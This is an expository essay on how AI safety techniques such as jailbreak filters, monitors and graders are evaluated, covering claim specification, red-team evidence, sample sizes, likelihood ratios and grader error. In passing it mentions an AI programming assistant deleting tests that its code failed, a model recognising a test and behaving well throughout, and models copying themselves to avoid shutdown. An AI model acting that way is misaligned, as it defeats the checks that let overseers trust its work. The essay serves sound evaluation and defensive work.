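# How evaluations of proposed AI safety techniques persuade researchers and regulators

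## What has to be shown, and to whom

An AI safety technique is any method meant to make an AI system less likely to cause harm. Developers of large AI models build such techniques into their products, researchers propose new ones, and governments have begun to ask which ones work. Evaluating a technique means gathering evidence on whether it works, or judging evidence that someone else gathered. The practice is still young and borrows from computer security, machine learning and medical trial statistics. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), both AI companies and outside evaluators described the science as far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend.

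The techniques are of very different kinds. A filter is a program that reads the messages going into or out of a model and blocks some of them, such as requests for help with making a nerve gas. A training method changes the model. For example, a developer might train a chatbot on thousands of harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, until it refuses similar requests without a filter. A detector, or monitor, looks for problems and reports them, as when a second model reads the logs of an AI programming assistant each night and flags the sessions in which the assistant deleted tests that its code had failed. An oversight procedure sets out what people must do, as when a bank lets an AI system draft payments but requires a clerk to approve each one above £1,000. Any of these becomes a safeguard once a developer installs it in a deployed system to stop misuse.

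Model testers, according to NPR, give a system a series of questions or scenarios and look at what it can do or how it misbehaves. Their results describe that one system. Testing a technique instead means measuring the difference between a system with the technique and a comparator, which is the same system without it or with a rival technique in its place.

Suppose testers send 1,000 harmful requests to a chatbot that has a new filter. A grader (the person, model or rule that decides whether an output counts as harmful) finds 20 harmful answers. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that the grader scores as successful, is therefore 2%. The testers then switch the filter off, send the same requests again and get 25 harmful answers. So the model's own training prevented nearly all the harmful answers, and the filter prevented only five more. The filter might still help much more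 on a model with weaker training. Testers can't work out the filter's effect on either model from the 2% alone.

### The anatomy of a claim

A company might announce, "Our filter stops jailbreaks." A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid. The announcement leaves almost every detail of the claim unspecified. The table lists the missing details and fills in each one with an invented but testable answer.

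| Part of the claim | What the announcement leaves open | A version someone can test |
|---|---|---|
| What the technique does | Does "stops" mean blocking the request, blocking the answer, or alerting a person? | Blocks a harmful answer before the user sees it |
| To which system | Which model, which version, reached how? | The company's chat model, in the version of 1 March, through the public website |
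| Against which threat | Who attacks, wanting what, knowing what, with how many tries? | Outsiders who know that a filter exists, seeking answers to 50 forbidden chemistry questions, with 100 attempts at each |
| Compared with what | Nothing | The same model with the filter off, and with the older filter it would replace |
| By how much | All jailbreaks? Most? | Cuts the share of questions that attackers get answered from 60% to below 5%, and below the older filter's share |
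| At what cost | Nothing | Refuses at most 1 extra harmless request in 200, and adds at most 10% to computing costs |

The testable version is longer and much less exciting, and it can turn out false, which is the point of it.

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, had to apply something like this table when they reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety. For an attack, they recorded the result together with the target model, the grader, the attackers' access and the number of attempts. For a defence, they recorded both its robustness and the reported loss of usefulness. Where a study left those details out, they dropped the number and kept only a narrower claim in words. A reader can treat a company's announcement the same way.

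The number of attempts an attacker makes deserves more attention than it usually gets. If each attempt on a forbidden question independently has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. A filter that blocks 99% of attempts can therefore still fail against most attackers who try a hundred times.

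The threat also has to include some account of what counts as harm. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a critique of how researchers compare attack success rates, notes that most jailbreaking studies equate safety with refusing harmful prompts, an assumption that is increasingly challenged. For example, a model that answers a question about explosives with useless chemistry hasn't refused, but it hasn't helped anyone either. A claim can also concern universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole set of forbidden requests. A filter might let through an occasional one-off trick and still block every universal jailbreak that testers try. A company concerned mainly with mass misuse could reasonably accept that, provided it claims no more than that.

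*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that automated testing can search efficiently within a stated threat but never finds a harm that the statement omits. A filter could pass every test in a long list of English prompts and still miss abuse written in local slang. The note recommends bringing in evaluators who work in settings unlike the developers' own, letting them widen the list of threats, and only then automating the search.

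A claim that a safeguard works should include its drawbacks, because a claim that leaves them out is trivial to satisfy. A filter that blocks every message, for example, has an attack success rate of zero. The usual drawback is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, as when a nurse asks about a lethal dose in order to avoid one and is refused. Computing time and staff hours count too, and may account for most of the drawbacks of an oversight procedure.

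### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever judges the evidence can accept a technique that fails or reject a technique that works. Different people pay in each case.

If a company accepts a weak filter, it releases a model that it would otherwise have held back, and perhaps drops an older safeguard as redundant. This first harms the victims of any fraud or attack the model then assists, most of whom had no say in the decision. The company suffers later, in reputation or in court, if anyone traces the harm back to it. If a company rejects a good filter, the public goes without a protection that was available. The inventors may lose their funding, and other groups may avoid the idea for years because somebody already tried it. The public's loss is hard to see because nobody can observe the attacks that the filter would have stopped.

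A little arithmetic shows why sensible people can disagree over identical evidence. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the technique works. Let *A* be the damage from accepting a technique that fails, and *R* the damage from rejecting one that works. Accepting carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*A*, and rejecting carries an expected loss of *pR*. Accepting is the better choice when

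*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If a wrong acceptance does nine times the damage of a wrong rejection, the technique needs a 90% chance of working. Now take a developer that bears only a third of the damage from a wrong acceptance and all of the loss from a wrong rejection. For that developer *A* is three times *R*, and a 75% chance is enough. With evidence that puts *p* at 80%, the developer should deploy and an official acting for the public should object, though both have read the evidence correctly. More data could settle that dispute by moving *p*. So could a liability rule that makes the developer pay for the rest of the damage. (In practice the choice is rarely all or nothing: a developer can run a doubtful filter alongside others, which lowers *A*.)

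### Who has to be convinced

Security researchers tend to start with a threat model, which specifies which parts of a system an attacker can reach and what would count as a successful attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that AI testing should do the same. Security researchers also give little weight to a red team (people or programs assigned to make a system or its safeguards fail) that found nothing, unless they know how hard it tried and whether it could adapt its attacks to the defence. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. Finding no failures in that time is weak evidence that the model would withstand an attacker who had a year.

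Machine-learning researchers seem to want experimental evidence from people they regard as colleagues. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) showed introductory pieces on AI safety to 28 authors from major machine-learning conferences, who rated how much they liked each piece, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The participants preferred technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers. They complained about philosophy, speculation and too much emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence. Unfamiliar vocabulary is another obstacle. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 58% had never heard of "scalable oversight" or had only heard the name. The term covers methods for supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors. Anyone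 who claims to have improved such a method has to explain its purpose to much of this audience.

Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that developers go through a cycle of testing, fixing and more testing before deciding whether to release a model. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), laboratories typically score a model's responses to a curated set of hostile prompts and compare the results with those of earlier versions or with a set threshold. A developer will therefore naturally compare a new technique with the safeguard already in place, and the technique has to improve on it by enough to justify the extra refusals and computing time. An academic paper that compares a new filter with no filter at all doesn't measure that improvement.

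Regulators usually cannot rerun an experiment, so they care about who ran it. NPR reported that the document six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The European Union's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers engage third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test the developers' systems. Regulators also need results that are relevant to a decision about a whole product, so some developers include their tests in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

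### Studies of what changes minds

Few studies directly examine changes of mind, as distinct from preferences. No published experiment appears to have given researchers or officials evidence about a particular AI safety technique and measured whether they came to believe in the technique. The closest studies examine beliefs about AI risk in general, or officials in other fields.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports a structured debate that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 between 11 AI experts worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Over eight weeks the participants read, argued and made forecasts, with the median sceptic spending 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused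 existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate explained little of even this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of their disagreement. They disagreed partly about what counts as evidence. Sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but expected real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities to sway them. One of the best near-term questions the groups found was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would report by 2030 that a model could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated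 that learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) is the journal version of the study.

Track records haven't settled the disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines forecasts from an earlier contest the institute held on risks to humanity. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress.

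The adversarial collaboration had 22 participants, some of them recommended by the funder's own staff, so we can't infer from it how AI researchers in general respond to evidence. Researchers in other fields can be stubborn too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

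Field ran a quicker, cheaper study. He emailed about 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Each participant rated nine statements about AI risk, read one of four short texts assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three texts were warnings about AI or technology, and the fourth, a WIRED article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, served as the baseline. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but no text had a statistically significant effect. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 per text, so the survey had low statistical power and could easily have missed a real effect. The baseline was also the only text about a safety technique, and none of the nine statements addressed whether the technique worked.

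Commenters pointed out at the time that the ratings in the study by Gates and Burns measured liking and agreement. A text can score well on such ratings by saying nothing its readers would dispute. The top-rated series spent little of its length on AI risk.

There is even less evidence on officials where AI is concerned. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites only one earlier study of US policymakers' opinions on the subject, a survey of 690 local officials. Researchers in other fields have run experiments, and some of the results are worrying for anyone who plans to present data to regulators. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to present results from evaluations of development programmes to policymakers, practitioners and researchers. Participants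 updated more on good news than on bad, and they were relatively insensitive to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain an estimate is. If officials read AI evidence the same way, they will lean towards accepting techniques that fail and will give uncertain estimates nearly as much weight as precise ones.

Other experiments are more encouraging. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay for the results of evaluations, valued larger samples more, and changed their beliefs when they learned the findings. Telling mayors about research on reminder letters for taxpayers made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the policy. Nakajima found that education policymakers also preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own, but had no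 preference between experimental and observational studies. Their beliefs changed greatly and lastingly only when the evidence came with a short, accessible explanation of how it was produced.

That last finding may be the most useful, because it is easy to act on. But it comes from schools, and the Brazilian result comes from a letter that costs almost nothing to send. Taxpayers and pupils aren't trying to defeat the policy the way an attacker tries to defeat a filter, and it isn't obvious that officials would respond as readily to evidence about AI.

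### Deciding in advance what counts as success

People who interpret the same result differently can at least agree beforehand on what it would mean. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, participants stated, years before the answer to each question would be known, how each possible answer would change their forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who starts at 1% and sees a 20% chance that some warning sign appears. The sceptic moves to 3.37% if it appears and to 0.41% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these two forecasts average to 1%, as they must for a consistent reasoner, so anyone whose belief would rise after a pass must let it fall after a failure. A developer who would celebrate a good red-team result but blame a bad one on an unrealistic red team therefore has no test, and neither does a critic who would dismiss a pass because the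 red team was too weak.

Testers who choose a measure after seeing the results can make a useless filter look good, even if nobody cheats. Suppose they could defensibly report results for any of four attempt limits, three graders and two sets of prompts, which makes 24 possible results, and suppose a useless filter has a 5% chance of looking good on any one of them. If the 24 were independent, the chance that at least one looked good would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. Real results overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. A hostile evaluator with the same freedom can make a good filter look bad just as easily.

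Ulurmak and Kurban therefore call for threat models and attempt limits to be specified before the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* adds a formula that a laboratory can use before the evaluation to calculate what it may claim, given the harm rate, the number of trials and the standard of proof. Some planned tests are too small to support the intended claim whatever the result, and it is much better to learn that before spending the budget.

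For the invented chemistry filter, the testers would write down the last column of the table, name the grader, and say what they will conclude if the filter meets its target for attacks but refuses too many harmless questions. They would date the document and give a copy to someone outside the team. They could still respond to surprises. If the filter passes and a tester then notices that it fails in Portuguese, they should report both results and include Portuguese in the next claim.

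## How many trials a claim needs

The testers of the chemistry filter have set their targets but still have to decide how many questions to ask. The arithmetic is short and mostly uses methods much older than language models.

### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose a filter lets a harmful answer through with probability *p* on each trial, independently of every other trial. The chance that it survives *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any value of *p* that would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

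(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. After 10,000 it is 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300. A company that wants to claim fewer than one failure in a million needs three million trials without a failure.

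A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two failures to 6.3/*n*. A team with one failure in 300 trials can still claim a rate below 1.6%. But it can't discard that batch and run new ones until it gets 300 trials with no failures, because even a bad filter will eventually produce such a batch.

The rule also applies to wrongful refusals. The chemistry filter is supposed to refuse at most 1 extra harmless request in 200. To show that it meets this target, the testers need at least 600 harmless requests with no wrongful refusals. If the filter's true rate is 1 in 400, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing this test, so the testers should plan a larger one that allows a few wrongful refusals.

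Two assumptions matter a great deal here. The trials have to be independent, and the test inputs have to resemble the inputs in real use. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur points out that a model might fail on a kind of request that hardly appears in the test but is common among users, in which case a clean test puts no limit at all on failures in use. Attackers make this worse, since someone who finds one input that works can send it every time. The bound also covers only the failures that the grader notices. (Hours of work by a human red team need a different calculation, because a hundred connected attempts by one person aren't a hundred independent trials.)

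### Comparing two rates

Suppose testers send *n* prompts to the system without the filter and another *n* to the system with it, and call each group an arm. If the true failure rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the observed difference has a standard error, meaning the typical size of its chance variation, of

√([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*).

Testers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, so they require the observed difference to exceed 1.96 standard errors. They also want a good chance of detecting a difference that does exist. This chance is the test's statistical power, and the usual target is 80%, which requires the true difference to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the cutoff. Setting the true difference equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

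*n* per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

For a filter that cuts harmful answers from 2% to 0.2%, this is 7.84 × 0.0216 / 0.000324, or about 520 prompts per arm.

Smaller improvements take many more prompts to detect. Detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per arm. Two of the best-known public lists of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, contain 520 and 400. Kaur simulated tests of those sizes and found they would detect the drop only 23% and 19% of the time. A developer whose technique really did halve the harm rate would probably see no significant effect, and might well abandon it.

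The formula assumes that failure counts follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when failures are few. A common rule of thumb is to use exact methods if either arm is expected to produce fewer than about five failures or five successes. When the failure rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the filtered arm is expected to produce only one failure, but the approximation causes little error in this case. Fisher's exact test, which uses the probability of every possible split of the failures between the two arms, still has 78% power with about 520 prompts per arm.

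The formula seriously underestimates how many questions are needed to test the chemistry filter. The filter is meant to cut the share of questions that attackers get answered from 60% to 5%, and for that the formula gives a sample size of just 8 questions per arm. Fisher's test has a power of about 49% with 8 questions per arm and about 84% with 13.

Testers can often get stronger evidence by sending the same prompts to both versions and comparing the results prompt by prompt. The chatbot gave 25 harmful answers to 1,000 requests without its filter and 20 with it. If these are treated as two separate samples, the difference is half a percentage point, give or take 1.3 points, and a filter with no effect would produce a gap at least that large about 45% of the time. But if the 20 requests that got harmful answers with the filter were all among the original 25, the filter changed five outcomes,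 all for the better. If it were equally likely to help or hurt, five changes would all go in the same direction about 6% of the time. The same data are then much stronger evidence for the filter, though they still fall just short of the usual 5% standard.

Two published percentages are not enough to run this comparison, so *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends keeping the outcome of every request. It also recommends equal numbers of tries, so if an attack gets five answers per request, the unmodified request should get five as well.

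### What a clean result is worth

The rule of three gives an upper bound, but a regulator may want to know how much a clean result should change their mind. Kaur addresses this question in a July 2026 paper. She works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company that could benefit from her conclusion that skilled attacks are often worth more than long lists of prompts. Her argument is elementary probability, though, and anyone can check it.

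She compares two hypotheses. Either the model produces harmful answers at an unacceptable rate *p*ᵤ, or it produces them at a lower, acceptable rate *p*ₛ. If the prompts are independent, a clean result on *n* of them has a likelihood ratio of

[(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ.

The likelihood ratio for a clean result is the probability of that result from the worse model divided by its probability from the better one. Multiplying the prior odds that the tested model is the worse one by this ratio gives the new odds. With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073. Someone who began at even odds should then think there is a 7% chance that the model is the worse one. With failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same person should only move from 50% to 44%.

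Kaur's table for 520 prompts compares a result with no harmful answers to a result with exactly one. She assumes throughout that the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, and measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The version below adds the direction of the evidence and the factor by which the odds change.

| Unacceptable rate | No harmful answers | One harmful answer |
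|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits towards safe (14 times) | 2.77 bits towards safe (6.8 times) |
| 0.5% | 1.88 bits towards safe (3.7 times) | 0.88 bits towards safe (1.8 times) |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits towards safe (1.3 times) | 0.63 bits towards unsafe (1.5 times) |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits towards safe (1.03 times) | 0.96 bits towards unsafe (1.9 times) |
| 0.001% | 0.004 bits towards safe (1.003 times) | 1.00 bits towards unsafe (2.0 times) |

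The arithmetic is right, except for a rounding error in the third decimal place of one entry. One observed failure and a set of trials with no failures carry equal weight when the unacceptable rate is about 0.13%, or 1 in 750. Below that rate, the observed failure carries more weight, and for very rare harms a set of trials with no failures provides almost no evidence.

Kaur correctly concludes that when the unacceptable rate is above 0.13%, getting no harmful answers is stronger evidence than getting one. But above about 0.27%, one harmful answer also counts in the model's favour. At a rate of 1%, for example, the worse model should give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts and the better model two or three, so one is fewer than expected from either. One harmful answer counts against the model only below about 0.27%, so the two results point in opposite directions, with the absence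 of harmful answers the stronger evidence, only between 0.13% and 0.27%.

The assumption that the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one also matters, because it means a single failure can at most double the odds against the claim. If a developer instead claims a tenfold reduction, from 0.1% to 0.01%, one harmful answer in 520 multiplies the odds against the claim by about 6. A failure can be even more decisive if the developer has claimed that something never happens. For example, one reproducible universal jailbreak refutes the claim that a filter blocks them all, regardless of the sample size.

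How large a shift in the odds to demand depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts at even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. That regulator needs a clean result that shifts the odds by a factor of 100. This takes 915 clean prompts if the unacceptable rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. If the unacceptable rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 clean prompts can't double the odds in favour of safety. For harms that rare, a developer will need some other kind of evidence.

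One alternative is to use a better attack. A harm rate depends on the testing procedure as well as the model, so Kaur replaces the two harm rates with the probability *q*₁ that a procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model and the probability *q*₀ that it elicits harm from an acceptable one. A red-team campaign might succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds shift towards safety by a factor of 9. At harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds as far.

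Suppose another campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. Its attack success rate against unsafe models is as high as the first campaign's, but a failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Five independent failures shift them by a factor of 7.6, still less than one failure of the first campaign. If a campaign succeeded against 90% of both kinds of model, a failure would give no evidence of whether the model was unsafe. The evidence comes from the gap between *q*₁ and *q*₀, and an attack success rate measures at most one of them.

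These campaign figures are invented, and real ones are hard to get. To estimate *q*₁, testers must run the whole procedure against a model they already know is unsafe. To estimate *q*₀, they need an acceptable model, and it is harder to be sure that a model is acceptable than that it is unsafe. Each trial is also a whole campaign, so an expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one based on the last answer, has run only one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or a fresh random seed.

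### Why 5,000 answers may be worth 909 trials

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Testers therefore often sample several answers per prompt. Sending 500 prompts 10 times each gives 5,000 answers, but they aren't independent, because a prompt that gets one harmful answer is more likely than the others to get another.

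The standard correction uses the correlation ρ between two answers to the same prompt. It is 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With *m* answers per prompt and *n* answers altogether, the effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

At ρ = 0.5, the testers' 5,000 answers are equivalent to 5,000/5.5, or about 909, independent trials. The testers would do better to write new prompts than to sample more answers to the existing ones, because even a million answers to each of the 500 prompts would leave the effective sample size just below 500/0.5 = 1,000.

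The correction is an approximation, and Kaur warns against treating the effective sample size as a real count in an exact formula. If all 5,000 answers are harmless, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.06% for 5,000 trials and 0.33% for 909. A beta-binomial model, which represents the correlation directly by allowing each prompt its own failure rate, gives about 0.20%. Treating each prompt as a single trial gives 0.6%, which is the safest choice for anyone who doesn't know ρ. Testers can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because they can't see whether failures cluster, so they have to use other data, such as a run with the filter switched off.

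This problem makes some published results hard to interpret. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported four on which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a set refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate users would care about.

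Different prompts can be related as well. Testers often write a few templates and fill them in many ways, or translate one list into several languages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much ignoring such grouping understates the standard error on ordinary tests of ability. The correct standard error was 1.9 times as large as the one that ignored the grouping on a set of maths problems that each appeared in ten languages, and three times as large on a reading test with many questions about each passage. In the extreme case, a model recognises the test and decides to behave well throughout (evaluation awareness). That one decision determines every answer, so the tester has in effect run a single trial.

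Whether the choice of prompts adds uncertainty depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the chemistry company claims only that its filter protects 50 named questions, those questions are the whole population, and repeated sampling can measure the rate as precisely as anyone likes. If it claims protection for forbidden chemistry in general, the 50 are a small sample, and sampling more answers to them can't substitute for testing more questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, which announced the publication, two models may differ significantly on the fixed set and still be indistinguishable on the wider population.

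### Error bars in theory and in practice

Miller, who works at Anthropic, wrote his paper because developers mostly treated the model with the highest test score as the best, without checking whether chance could explain the difference. His advice, which became a common starting point, was to report a standard error with every score, adjust it for related questions, compare models question by question, and calculate a test's power before running it. In one of his examples, a test needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 percentage points between two models.

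Miller also warned against reducing noise by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. This can make its answers nearly repeatable, so the results look less noisy, but they come from a model that behaves differently from the one people will use. In one of his examples, the change triples the variation between questions.

A few months later, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argued in *Position* that the usual confidence interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, shouldn't be used with fewer than a few hundred data points. The method is least reliable when a test records no failures. If a filter stops all 20 attacks in a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though 20 attacks had proved the filter perfect.

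Bowyer and colleagues tested several methods of calculating confidence intervals on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which researchers calculate by repeatedly resampling their data, also did badly. The Wilson interval, which still gives a sensible range when there are no failures, did well, as did a simple Bayesian interval that treats every failure rate as equally likely before the test. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is also valid but tends to be wider than necessary. Miller's correction was unreliable for small tests with related questions, where the only reliable method was a Bayesian one that modelled the grouping.

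A few hundred prompts may not be enough for a safety test, because the number of failures matters more than the number of prompts. For example, if a filter's true failure rate is 0.2%, a test with 520 prompts has a 35% chance of finding no failures. When that happens, the usual method for calculating a 95% interval reports a failure rate of 0% with no uncertainty. The nominal 95% interval therefore misses the true rate at least 35% of the time.

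Official guidance on statistical practice has begun to appear, mainly for tests of ability. Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators state their statistical assumptions, and they demonstrate a generalised linear mixed model on 22 language models and three sets of questions. This method estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model. NIST reports that it often gives narrower intervals than simple averages do, but requires more assumptions. NIST has also circulated a draft on automated testing, which was open for comment until the end of March 2026.

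This effort largely leaves out tests of safeguards. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, explicitly excludes safeguard and red-team testing, as well as the interpretation of results. A team that wants to test a filter against attackers therefore has to piece together its statistical methods from work written for other purposes.

Nobody appears to have counted how often papers that propose safety techniques report uncertainty, but reviewers have done so for papers that introduce AI tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 papers that introduced tests for language models and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Those papers date from 2018 to 2024, so nearly all came before Miller's advice, and only a minority concerned safety. A closer match is *How Should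 AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks. It found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on simple pass or fail rates, typically without confidence intervals, although 94% acknowledged uncertainty somewhere, usually in a disclaimer.

Developers' documents seem no better. In a preliminary review of nine of them, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials were correlated. Without both counts, an outside reader can't apply even the rule of three.

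Good practice isn't especially difficult. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a defence against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, reports Wilson intervals for its safety results on five sets of 500 to 1,400 dialogues. It flags one exception, a model scored on only 300. For the average across the sets, it uses a bootstrap that keeps related dialogues together. The paper acknowledges that its intervals settle some comparisons much more clearly than others. On one model, the defence beats its strongest rival by nearly nine times the margin of error. Its two tests of over-refusal are smaller, with 250 and 340 prompts. Even a perfect score on the larger one would rule out only wrongful refusal rates above about 0.9%, so a developer with the chemistry filter's target of 1 in 200 would need a bigger test.

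## Graders, labels and measurement error

The sample sizes so far are for a grader that is always right, but real graders make mistakes. When harmful answers are rare, a modest error rate can hide most of a good filter's effect.

### From an input to a score

Testers send an input to a system, a grader decides whether the output is harmful, and the testers combine these decisions into a score. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's work on filters against weapons-related requests. The input was a forbidden question about a toxin, and the output was an answer in French. An automated grader compared the answer with a model-written checklist of twelve technical details and gave it 6 out of 12. Whether that counts as a successful attack depends on a threshold that someone has to choose.

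Errors can enter at every step. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large jailbreaking study and finds that answering many of them would not violate any company's usage policy, reasonably interpreted. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and a model that gave them would raise the attack success rate without harming anyone. An output may be in a cipher that the grader can't read. When graders use a checklist, a correct answer that uses a different method earns few points, and an answer that repeats the checklist's mistakes earns full marks.

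### Checking a grader against people

Early jailbreaking studies often counted an attack as successful if the answer didn't begin with a stock refusal phrase. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) drew attention to answers that don't refuse but contain nothing useful. Its grader first checks for a refusal and then scores how specific and convincing the answer is. Its average scores were very close to human ones. Of the earlier graders in the comparison, only HarmBench's was also very close. StrongREJECT's own developers ran that comparison, so independent comparisons deserve more weight.

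Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six graders on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. One set has 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, and people judged 73 of them to be successful attacks. The JailbreakBench grader agreed with the human label 85.5% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that called every answer harmless would have agreed 78% of the time. Mu's percentages imply these counts:

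| | Grader: harmful | Grader: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: harmful | 55 | 18 | 73 |
| People: harmless | 30 | 227 | 257 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers the grader flags, here 55 out of 73, or 75%. Specificity is the share of harmless answers it does not flag, here 227 out of 257, or 88%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is about 0.60. More than a third of the answers the grader flagged were harmless.

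Other graders did better. StrongREJECT's method matched human labels on 89.5% of one set and 93.0% of the other, and the newer JADES reached 92.3% and 95.2%. Mu ran five of the six graders on the same underlying model, so the results compare methods and may not match the graders as released. On the set where three people labelled each answer, their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so some of the graders' apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels.

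Testers often have to choose which kind of grading error to accept. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, compared two graders with human labels. Llama Guard flagged many harmless answers. GPT-4.1-mini flagged far fewer but agreed less with the human labels overall.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. It compared four well-known graders with 6,642 human labels of answers from four open-weight models under attack, and found that the graders did only slightly better than chance on average. The labels cover only answers that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged, which leaves out the plain refusals that almost any grader gets right. The figures therefore describe performance on difficult cases, and accuracy over a whole test would be higher.

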